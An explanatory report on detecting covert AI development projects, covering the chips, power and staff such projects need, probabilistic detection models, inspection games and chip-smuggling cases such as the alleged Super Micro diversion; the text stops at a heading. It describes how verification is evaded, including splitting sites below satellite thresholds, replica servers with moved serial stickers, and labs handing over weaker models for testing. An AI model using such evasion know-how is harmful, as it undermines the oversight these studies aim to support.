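# Detecting covert AI projects: bottom-up models, points of exposure and lessons from hidden weapons programmes

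## What a covert AI project is and what it needs

A covert AI project develops advanced artificial intelligence while its owner deliberately hides the project's existence, scale or purpose from a rival state, a regulator or treaty partners. The owner can be a government, a company, or a company working on a government's behalf. Ordinary business secrecy does not count. If a firm announces a new data center but guards its source code, everyone concerned still knows that the work is going on and roughly how large it is.

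Most writing on covert AI projects comes from the study of verification, the part of arms control that checks whether the other side is keeping to an agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for concern, which is that a state that restrains its own AI while a rival secretly continues could end up at a strategic disadvantage. States may therefore refuse any limit they cannot check.

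The owner of a covert project may hide the site, its use or the capability of the models developed there. If the site is hidden, outsiders do not know that the data center exists. If the use is hidden, they know about the data center and may even have counted its chips, but the owner runs a forbidden job there and reports a harmless one. If the capability is hidden, they know about the laboratory and broadly what it works on, but the laboratory understates what its models can do or hands over a weaker model for testing.

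Baker and colleagues divide verification in much the same way. An inspectorate would have to confirm that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips, that owners have accounted for all use of known data centers, and that declared models have the origins and properties their makers claim. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives nearly the same list: locate the chips, check that known chips are not doing a large training run, and check that tests of a model are genuine.

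Most of what follows concerns the hidden site, because checks on use and on capability can only be applied to a building or laboratory that somebody has already found. In practice the cases overlap, since an owner can stock a hidden site by diversion, which means moving chips from a known, permitted use to an undeclared one.

### The inputs

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, depends on a fairly short list of inputs. The best known is the AI chip, a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and factories, mostly TSMC's in Taiwan, etch the circuits. Other companies make the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and packaging plants join the memory to the processor. Few companies can do any of this at the leading edge, which Scher and Thiergart give as one reason to track the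 chips instead of hunting for secret buildings.

Chips need a building with electricity and cooling. One Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat that air or water must carry away. A reasonable working figure is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling, so 10,000 chips need about 14 megawatts.

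Thousands of chips training one model together need very fast links because they must keep exchanging partial results. Producing text for users needs much less traffic between distant chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible control based on this difference. Chips would sit in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The outside links could carry text but would be too slow for efficient training across groups.

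The remaining inputs are harder to count. A project needs researchers and engineers who have done this kind of work, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), and data, which now includes a good deal of material generated by other AI models. It also needs money, much of which goes on chips. To some extent, one input can replace another. Better algorithms let a project reach the same capability with fewer chips, and a project that starts from a finished model, published or stolen, skips one of the most expensive stages.

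### What the computing power is for

Developers use computing power, or compute, for training, inference and research experiments. In training, chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it predicts its data well (pre-training) and then performs useful tasks well (post-training). Inference means running the finished model. Research experiments are smaller training runs and tests that staff use to find out which methods are worth trying in a large run.

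A hidden project needs all three. Without experiments, its staff would have to copy a known recipe or commit all their chips to an untested one. They would also need inference to use the finished model. Inference is now part of development too, because post-training often has a model attempt a very large number of problems and learn from the results, and because laboratories use their models to write code for the next ones.

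An agreement that caps only the size of a single pre-training run would therefore leave much uncovered. Scher and Thiergart use such a cap as their working example, partly to keep the analysis tractable, and concede that future rules may need to cover post-training and inference instead.

### The scale of the world's compute

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, and a chip that performs twice as many operations per second counts as two. The unit is rough because it does not account for memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one because it performs as many operations per second as the H100, but it runs large models faster because it has much more memory.

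Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total near two million H100e. Epoch AI's figures also imply that about 1.2 million H100e came from legal purchases and domestic production. Its range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so the total could be anywhere between about 1.5 and 2.8 million. The world stock is several times larger. There is no public census of it, but chip makers' sales suggest well above ten million H100e, most of it owned by a few American companies.

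Much of that stock sits in very large sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes data centers the size of small cities, each using the output of an entire power plant. A large plant delivers about a gigawatt, enough for some 700,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a site using them would get more H100e from the same power.

A project that worries verifiers can be far smaller. Baker and colleagues set the lower bound of "large-scale" use at thousands of chips running for multiple months, and Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest holding that could join others in a distributed training run. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, so 5,000 of them running at 40% of that rate for 180 days would complete about 3 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model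 poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. A 5,000-chip site would reach that threshold in about two months on roughly 7 megawatts, less than a hundredth of what a gigawatt site draws. The leading companies' models take much more compute, so the site would not catch up with them by size alone.

### Why an actor would hide a project

Some motives for secrecy exist even where no agreement restricts AI. One is fear of spies and saboteurs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's supply chain, with chip fabrication and packaging largely in Taiwan, would risk embedding Chinese trojan horses in its own data centers. A government that believes this has a reason to conceal where its most important systems run. Another motive is to hide violations of existing law. A Chinese firm that holds smuggled American chips will hide them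 whatever it uses them for. A state might also keep a large project quiet to avoid provoking its rival into a faster race.

But developers also have strong reasons to build in the open. Public announcements help companies attract investors, customers and recruits. Concealment is also less efficient, because a builder who wants to avoid notice may have to give up the largest and cheapest sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centers as long as nothing restricts frontier development. Under those conditions, a state is more likely to hide the purpose or results of the work than the building.

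A small covert project matters more under an agreement to stop large training runs than in an open race. In a race, a state that hides 1% of its compute adds almost nothing to what it is already doing in public. If both sides have stopped large training runs, the same 1% may be the only frontier project in the world, and it can keep advancing while the others are paused. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to work covertly and spread a training run over many smaller sites, so they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

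The penalty for cheating grows with the potential gain. A violator who is caught may lose the agreement and the restraint it placed on the other side, and may face retaliation. The appeal of cheating therefore depends largely on the odds of detection. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has tried to estimate those odds in detail. It wants the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", as Axios reported in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

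### Who would look, and with what powers

| | With no agreement | Under an agreement with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | Intelligence services, with satellites, intercepted signals, informants and hacking; export-control officers, with sales records and criminal investigations | The same services, plus inspectors who follow chips from the factory onward and may demand access to a suspect building if the text allows it |
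| Hidden use | Intelligence services; a domestic regulator, where the law lets it demand records | Inspectors at the declared site, with power readings, network taps, chip logs and repeat runs of declared jobs |
| Hidden capability | Domestic regulators and outside testers, as far as the law or the company lets them in; employees who speak up | Testers with access to the model and some means of confirming that it is the right one |

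In the table, a declared site is one whose existence and contents the owner has reported to the other party or to an inspectorate. The satellites and signals interception are national technical means, the arms-control term for remote collection that a state carries out itself and without the other side's permission. These methods work with or without a treaty, but they observe only from outside. Counting what is inside a site takes inspectors, who can enter only the places that the agreement opens.

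It is uncertain how much of the right-hand column could work today. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features within the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think violators could probably get round the technical layers until substantial further research is done. The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear. The success of a whistleblower programme, for instance, depends on how many accomplices the project has and how loyal they are. They include satellite images only as a supplement.

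Scher and Thiergart agree that most technical methods need years of development, but they stress that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. These measures help against diversion from declared sites but not against undeclared chips. Hidden capabilities would be hard to detect even with a secure way to prove that the tested model is the one in use, because the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

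### The state of US–China talks in late 2026

None of the inspection powers in the table exists between the United States and China, but the two governments do talk about AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce announced on 24 September 2026 that they had held their first dialogue on AI under the mechanism for trade consultations. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that week, and at the end of it both governments published short commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes them. The governments agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese text calls the subject AI, while the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

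The incident channel would carry warnings about accidents and attacks, but it would give neither side a way to look for hidden projects. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

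Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would take place. Bessent described a second understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

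The binding limits are American export controls, which Washington imposes on its own. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the rule tightens scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such rules give Chinese buyers and renters of compute a reason to conceal what they have. They also give American officials powers over American exporters, but no right to enter a data center in China.

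The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that in early December a fourth meeting between the two presidents was days away. It also said that the two militaries had been working in November to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, and that progress had been slow. Such a memorandum is far less intrusive than inspecting data centers.

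## How a bottom-up model of concealment and detection works

A bottom-up model estimates the chance of detecting a covert AI project from what the project would need. An analyst assumes a goal and size for the project, works out the chips, power, sites, staff and time it would require, and lists the channels through which each of these could expose it. The analyst then assigns each channel a yearly probability of detection, combines these probabilities to estimate the likely time to detection, and compares that with the time the project needs to reach a dangerous capability.

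The other way to get an estimate is to count how often outsiders found similar projects in the past. The public record holds too few covert AI projects for that, so the cases would have to come from hidden weapons programmes, which needed different materials and people.

### From a goal to a list of inputs

The project's numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government wants to train a model in secret using 5 × 10^26 operations, and has 20,000 H100e for the project. At 40% of their peak rate, these chips complete about 2.5 × 10^26 operations a year. Experiments and inference take half of that, so the training takes four years. Collecting the chips and fitting out a building takes another year at the start, so the project lasts five years. It draws 28 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and employs 200 people, including technicians and guards.

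The project's goal and the supply of chips limit the sizes the analyst can consider. A project with 1,000 chips would be too small, because the same training would take eighty years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips have no owner whom outsiders can trace, and treats that as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. By Epoch AI's estimate, the chips smuggled into China would also be enough to supply a 20,000-chip project many times over. Since the analyst does not know which size the owner would choose, it makes sense to run the model for several.

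### From inputs to yearly probabilities

| Input | What an outsider might notice | Detection channel | Chance per year (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | Missing stock, odd buyers | Chip accounting | 10% |
| 200 staff | Someone talks, or specialists drop out of sight | Informants and whistleblowers | 15% |
| A building | Construction, cooling equipment | Satellite images | 5% |
| Daily coordination | Messages, network traffic | Intercepted signals and hacking | 10% |
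| 28 megawatts | A large, steady load | Power records | 5% |

Each figure is the chance that the channel identifies the project during one year, given that nobody has found it yet. A vague suspicion does not count as identifying it.

An analyst can make such a figure less arbitrary by splitting it into coverage and recognition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for this from auditing theory. An auditor examines m items out of n and recognises a fault in an examined item with probability d. The chance of finding a given fault is then dm/n in one round and 1 − (1 − dm/n)^c over c rounds. If the auditor examines 8 items out of 20 and has an 80% chance of recognising a fault in an examined item, the chance of finding it is 32% in one round and 69% over three. In a satellite search, n would be the number of candidate buildings, m the number that analysts study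 closely, and d the chance that they recognise a data center when they look at one.

The formula assumes that each round is an independent chance of detection, which is doubtful for a disguised building. Analysts who mistook it for a warehouse last year will probably do so again unless they get a different kind of image.

The probabilities also depend on size, and the effect varies by channel. Koopmanschap and Barten look for the "breaking point" of each method, the facility size below which it stops working. A site with 10,000 H100e has large water-cooled chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container. The probability of detection by satellite therefore drops steeply somewhere below 10,000 H100e, rather than shrinking in proportion to the project.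 Koopmanschap and Barten concede that this threshold rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They expect human sources to become less effective too, because a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

### Combining the channels

Suppose the channels are independent, so that a failure in one tells the analyst nothing about the others. A project then survives a year only if every channel misses it, and survives T years only if that happens T times in a row:

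Chance of escaping for T years = [(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)]^T

For the five channels in the table, the chance of escaping detection for one year is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 62%. Over five years it is 0.62 to the fifth power, or about 9%, so the chance of detection is about 91%. Informants, the best single channel, would give only a 56% chance over the same period. Most of the optimism about detection comes from this calculation, which shows that detection becomes very likely when several channels that are each weak alone operate together for several years.

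Using the exponent T is valid only if the probabilities stay the same from year to year, which they may not. If chip accounting can reveal the project only in its first year, while the government is acquiring the chips, the five-year probability of detection falls from 91% to 86%. An analyst who has separate estimates for construction and later operation can multiply together each year's probability of the project staying undetected, instead of raising a single probability to a power.

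### When channels fail together

The assumption that detection channels are independent is the one most likely to be wrong. A government that is careful about its staff is probably also careful about its purchases and communications, so a project that escapes detection through one channel is more likely than average to escape it through the others.

To see how much this matters, suppose that half of covert projects are badly hidden and half are well hidden. For a badly hidden project, every probability in the table is 1.8 times as high, so informants, for instance, have a 27% chance per year. For a well-hidden one, the multiplier is 0.2, which gives informants a 3% chance. The average probability for each channel is unchanged.

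| Chance of detection within | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | 38% | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| Badly hidden project | 59% | 83% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Well-hidden project | 9% | 17% | 37% | 60% |
| Half of each kind | 34% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

The chance of detection within five years falls from 91% to 68%. Outsiders would have found a careless project anyway, so the extra effort they in effect get against it is mostly wasted and does not make up for what they lose against a careful one. The same thing happens if the uncertainty is about the searchers rather than the project. An analyst who does not know how good the intelligence services are at this, and puts the average into the formula, will overstate the chance of detection.

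Time also helps detection less than the simple formula predicts. After five years without a discovery, about 98% of the surviving projects are well hidden, and the chance of finding a survivor in the sixth year is around 10%. If the channels were independent, that chance would still be 38%.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent". This is plausible for the technical layers, since a flaw in a chip's security features need not affect a power meter outside the chip. The layers that rely on people are less independent, because whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the recruitment of informants all get weaker when a small group of loyal employees runs the project.

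Correlation can also help the searchers. Analysts can use an odd purchase, even if it proves nothing, to decide which building to photograph and whose messages to read. The formula omits such leads because it counts a channel only when that channel identifies the project by itself. Including them would raise the estimated chance of detection, at least for services that share what they know.

### Size and splitting

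A larger project finishes sooner but leaves more to notice. With 40,000 chips, the invented project would complete its training in two years instead of four and last three years in all. If its yearly chance of discovery rose from 38% to 55%, its overall chance would stay at 91%. If the yearly chance rose by less, the larger project would be less likely to be discovered.

That calculation favours larger projects because it counts only the operations in one training run. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. If the four years of work in the example followed that rule, doubling the chips would shorten them to about 2.8 years, and the larger project would be worse off than the smaller one if its yearly chance of discovery exceeded 46%.

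An owner may also split the project among several sites. Ten sites with 2,000 chips each would draw 2.8 megawatts apiece, well under the size at which satellite searches work reliably. Splitting the project doesn't help it evade chip accounting, since the same 20,000 chips still have to be missing from somebody's records. More people would know something about the project, because ten sites need ten sets of technicians and guards. The sites must also exchange data, which adds network traffic.

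Even for satellite images, the gain from splitting one large site into ten is uncertain. If analysts have a chance q of recognising each site in a year, their chance of recognising at least one of the ten is 1 − (1 − q)^10. This is lower than the 5% chance for the single large site only if q is below about 0.5%. Finding one site may lead investigators to the other nine through shared suppliers or network links, but if it does not, nine-tenths of the project carries on.

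The project size that matters also shrinks over time. In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models what happens after a frontier developer has demonstrated a capability. The cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so a growing number of actors have a private reason to acquire it. The gap between this demand and the access that a governance regime will tolerate widens.

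In a detection model, a fall in the compute needed for a given capability makes covert projects harder to find in two ways. First, each project can be smaller. If the compute needed halved every year, a project that now takes 20,000 chips and 28 megawatts would take 5,000 chips and 7 megawatts after two years. Second, if the number of projects also grows, some may go undetected even when the detection rate is high. Ten separate projects that each face a 91% chance of discovery have only a 38% chance of all being found.

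### Whether detection comes in time

Detection is of little use unless it leaves the other side enough time to confirm the finding, decide what to do and do it before the model is finished. Gan states that, for a leading country that has paused its own work, the delay before detection plus the delay before the country's response takes effect must be shorter than the time the hidden project needs to catch up.

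If confirmation and response take a year, the useful period in the invented example is four years instead of five. The chance of timely discovery is then 85% with independent channels and 64% with the mix of well-hidden and badly hidden projects.

A project with a head start is much harder to stop. If it begins from a stolen model and needs only two years, the chance of finding it with a year left to respond is 38% with independent channels and 34% with the mix. Correlation makes little difference over so short a period. Because the head start matters so much, an analyst who has to choose should probably find out how close the rival already is rather than refine the satellite estimate.

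### What alarms and silence should do to belief

So far we have assumed that the project exists. A real analyst does not know whether one exists and has to judge from alarms and their absence. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the analyst should change their belief. It requires a prior (the probability before the new evidence), the sensitivity (the chance of an alarm if a project exists) and the false alarm rate (the chance of an alarm if none exists).

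With a prior of 5%, a sensitivity of 60% (about what the five independent channels achieve in two years) and a false alarm rate of 10%, 1,000 cases would include 50 with a project, and 30 of those would produce an alarm. Of the 950 cases without a project, 95 would also produce an alarm. Only 30 of the 125 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the probability of a project from 5% to 24%. The 875 cases without an alarm would include 20 projects, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 2%.

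Even when a fairly good system raises an alarm, the odds are therefore still about three to one against there being a project. Scher and Thiergart say that some of the methods they list may not be able, on their own, to tell a data center from other underground construction, which is one way false alarms arise.

The result depends heavily on the prior. The same alarm raises belief from 1% to only 6%, but from 50% to 86%. Two governments with different priors can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether to act on it.

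A second alarm of the same quality would raise the probability from 24% to about 65% if it were independent of the first, but often it is not. If a cryptocurrency mine caused the first alarm through its power use, its cooling equipment may cause another. Two alarms from unconnected sources, such as a chip ledger and an informant, therefore deserve far more weight than two triggered by the same building's power use and cooling.

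The problem with the escape formula also affects what can be inferred from finding nothing. Assume a 5% prior probability that a covert project exists, and no false alarms. Five years without a discovery lower that probability to about 0.5% if the channels are independent. With the mix of well-hidden and badly hidden projects, they lower it only to 1.7%, almost all of which is the probability of a well-hidden project.

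### Games between inspectors and violators

The calculations above treat the probabilities as fixed, but each side adjusts its effort to what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the study of such interdependent choices, includes a long literature on inspection.

In the simplest inspection game, a violator gains g if nobody inspects and loses F if somebody does. Violation and compliance are equally attractive when the chance of inspection is g/(g + F), which is 50% if g and F are equal. Making the penalty F four times as large lowers this to 20%, so the inspector can inspect less often and still keep the violator indifferent. The violator's rate of cheating depends on the inspector's own costs and rewards, so harsher penalties reduce inspection but leave the amount of cheating unchanged.

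*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises the research on this result, known as the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts. An analyst whose detection model assumes a treaty with severe penalties should therefore check whether governments would still pay for as much monitoring.

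Gan's paper applies inspection theory to an AI pause, in which a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop advancing their AI. Each country pays for monitoring, then either complies or advances in secret. Monitoring turns up evidence of a violation at random, at an average rate of m times per month. The evidence counts only if it arrives within the response window of w months, so the chance of catching a violator is 1 − e^(−mw). This is the continuous-time version of the escape formula, with all the detection channels combined into one rate.

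The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends on the payoffs. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side does not answer, and 1.0 from the open race that follows if the other side finds out in time. Cheating and complying are equally good when the chance of detection is (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. A fairly modest monitoring system is therefore enough to deter cheating, but at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

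The window shrinks as the pause goes on. Neither country's AI advances, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. Gan's follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year in and 5.7 months if it started two years in. Shorter windows require more monitoring, and after 18.9 months in the example, the cost exceeds what the countries are willing to pay. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start.

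The five invented channels together give a 38% chance of detection in a year, which would pass this test at the start of the pause. A year later, they would have only 8.6 months to detect a project, so the chance would fall to 29% and they would fail the test.

All of Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the 32% threshold depends heavily on the assumed value of an unanswered secret advance. If that value were 10 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require 83% detection. The highest monitoring rate that the countries in the example would accept gives at most a 49% chance of detection in a 12-month window. The low threshold should therefore offer little reassurance to someone who thinks that the first country to reach much more capable AI would gain lasting dominance.

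Gan also points out that being overtaken is a loss in this game by assumption. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

Another gap in the game is that every violator faces the same chance of detection and knows what it is. In the correlated example, a government that believes its project is well hidden would expect a 9% chance of detection in the first year, far below 32%, and would go ahead. Deterrence depends on how well hidden owners believe their projects are, and they may well be overconfident.

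*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that a state would break an agreement only if it believed the other was already doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does. If the paper is right, verification does not need to be perfect, but it must keep each state's suspicion of the other below the level, short of certainty, at which it would cheat too.

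Gan keeps the prisoner's dilemma but, like *The Manhattan Trap*, still finds that imperfect detection can deter cheating. The two works differ on why a state would cheat. If the motive is fear, as in *The Manhattan Trap*, false alarms are harmful because they create the suspicion that leads a state to break out, whereas if it is ambition, missed projects are a greater worry than false alarms.

### How far to trust the probabilities

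The main weakness of a bottom-up model is that most of its probabilities are judgements. No one has observed enough covert AI projects to measure, for example, how often an informant exposes one in the first year. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the range of what is possible under active concealment "carries large uncertainty", and that public information gives little idea of what intelligence agencies could achieve with all their methods together. The model's 91% probability of detection within five years is also a guess, because it comes from multiplying five guesses. These guesses may share an error, since an expert who overrates one channel may overrate them all. Halving every figure in the table lowers the five-year probability from 91% to 69%.

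The reply is that people who decide about agreements make these judgements anyway, usually without writing them down, and that a model at least shows which of them matter. In the invented example, the satellite figure matters little. Setting it to zero gives an 88% chance of detection over five years, and doubling it gives 93%. Cutting the informant figure from 15% to 5% has a larger effect, lowering the chance to 84%. Two other assumptions matter much more. The chance falls to 68% if the channels can fail together, and to 61% if the project lasts two years instead of five.

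Varying the model's numbers is useful, but it tests only the assumptions that somebody thought to include. It won't reveal a missing detection channel, or a kind of project that needs far fewer chips than anyone expects. It therefore makes sense to report a range of results under explicitly different assumptions, and to check them against how long real secret programmes remained hidden.

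## Accounting for chips: production, sales, smuggling and rental

The hypothetical project in the previous section had 20,000 chips, and chip accounting had a 10% chance of exposing it each year. Whether real inspectors could do that well depends on who keeps records of AI chips and how closely those records agree.

### From lithography machine to data center

An AI chip starts as part of a silicon wafer. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on the wafer with light, and after hundreds of further steps the factory cuts it into pieces called dies. A packaging plant mounts one or two dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another company builds the packaged chips into servers and sells the servers to data center owners, directly or through distributors.

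| Step | Who holds the records | How concentrated the step is | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands; Nikon and Canon in Japan for older types | ASML alone makes the most advanced type | A factory with more machines than its declared output needs |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three leading producers | Memory with no matching AI chips |
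| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan; SMIC in China | TSMC makes most leading chips | Wafers for a designer with no known customers |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few contractors | A handful of companies | More finished chips than the designer reports selling |
| Server assembly | Dell, Super Micro, Foxconn and others | Perhaps a dozen large companies | Serial numbers that never turn up at a customer's site |
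| Sale and resale | Distributors, brokers, cloud companies, customs offices | Hundreds of companies | A buyer without the building or power to use the chips |
| Data center | The owner and its electricity supplier | Thousands of sites | Chips on the books that are missing from the racks |

The first four steps are the easiest to audit because few companies carry them out and their records can be compared. An H100, for instance, has five working stacks of memory. If memory makers had delivered ten million stacks for H100s and Nvidia reported only 1.9 million chips, enough memory for another 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Spoilage during packaging might explain some of the gap.

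Fabrication records can also expose a customer who is buying for somebody else. TSMC came under investigation for its role in making AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). TSMC had alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 puts more of the burden of detecting such buyers on the factories. Factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under strict export controls, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

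Records get worse after assembly, because a server may pass through a distributor, a cloud company and a freight firm in three countries before anyone switches it on. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Some importing countries are also starting to collect records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With both figures, an official could check whether a company uses enough electricity to run the chips it has imported.

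Most of these records belong to companies in the United States and allied countries. The US government can demand or request many of them, but the Chinese government cannot. An agreement that let China check American declarations would therefore have to give Chinese inspectors access to some of these records.

### The accounting identity

The basic sum in chip accounting is a subtraction:

Chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips retired

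A chip counts as located if someone has verified where it is, and as retired if there is good evidence that its owner has destroyed it or that it no longer works. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium in much the same way.

Each term has an error, and the combined error can be nearly as large as the result. Suppose that companies have made 20 million chips (±3%), that inspectors have located 18.5 million (±2%), and that owners have retired 500,000 (±200,000). One million chips are then unaccounted for, which matches Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the number without a traceable owner. If the errors are independent, the margin on that million is √(0.6² + 0.37² + 0.2²), or about 0.73 million, so the true figure could be from about 270,000 to 1.7 million.

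A hidden project with 20,000 chips would have 0.1% of the 20 million, a share many times smaller than this margin. Worldwide totals can therefore cap the combined size of all hidden projects, but they can't reveal one of ordinary size. To detect one, inspectors need a ledger that lists every chip by serial number. If a chip goes missing, they can then question its last known owner, however uncertain the total is.

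The ledger also has to record each chip's model. Epoch AI's figures imply that one Nvidia B200, the H100's successor, counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 8,000 missing B200s would be enough for the whole invented project.

### Megaspeed and Super Micro

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is an example of this subtraction. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000, more than a third of the total, which could be in storage, in transit, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or in China.

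Journalists brought the gap to public attention, and Megaspeed is now under criminal investigation in the United States. The company says it obeys export-control law and will cooperate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

The Super Micro case is larger, and the evidence is more detailed. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent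 them to China.

Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If those servers held the same mix of chips as the rest, the network moved about 29,000 H100e in roughly three weeks, more than the invented project needs.

NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the early warnings came from inside Super Micro, where the compliance team held up shipments and began audits when Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and found a "friendly" auditor. Company-1 also lacked the data centers to house what it was buying, and the defendants allegedly helped produce false leases to hide this. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 80,000 chips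 need about 112 megawatts. An auditor who had asked a utility about Company-1's power supply, instead of relying on the leases, might have noticed the problem early.

Physical inspections were also open to deception. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with replica servers that did not work. For a Commerce Department inspection in December, they reused some of the replicas after moving serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

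Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

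The alleged scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before it became public. Officials knew earlier, and Epoch AI notes a long gap between a Commerce Department hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment. The 29 months are therefore an upper limit on the detection lag, the time before an outside party identifies the activity. Investigators also obtained messages about where in China the servers were to go, so a smuggling case can lead investigators to the sites that use the chips, although the indictment concerns the sellers.

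### How Epoch AI and CNAS estimate the unseen part

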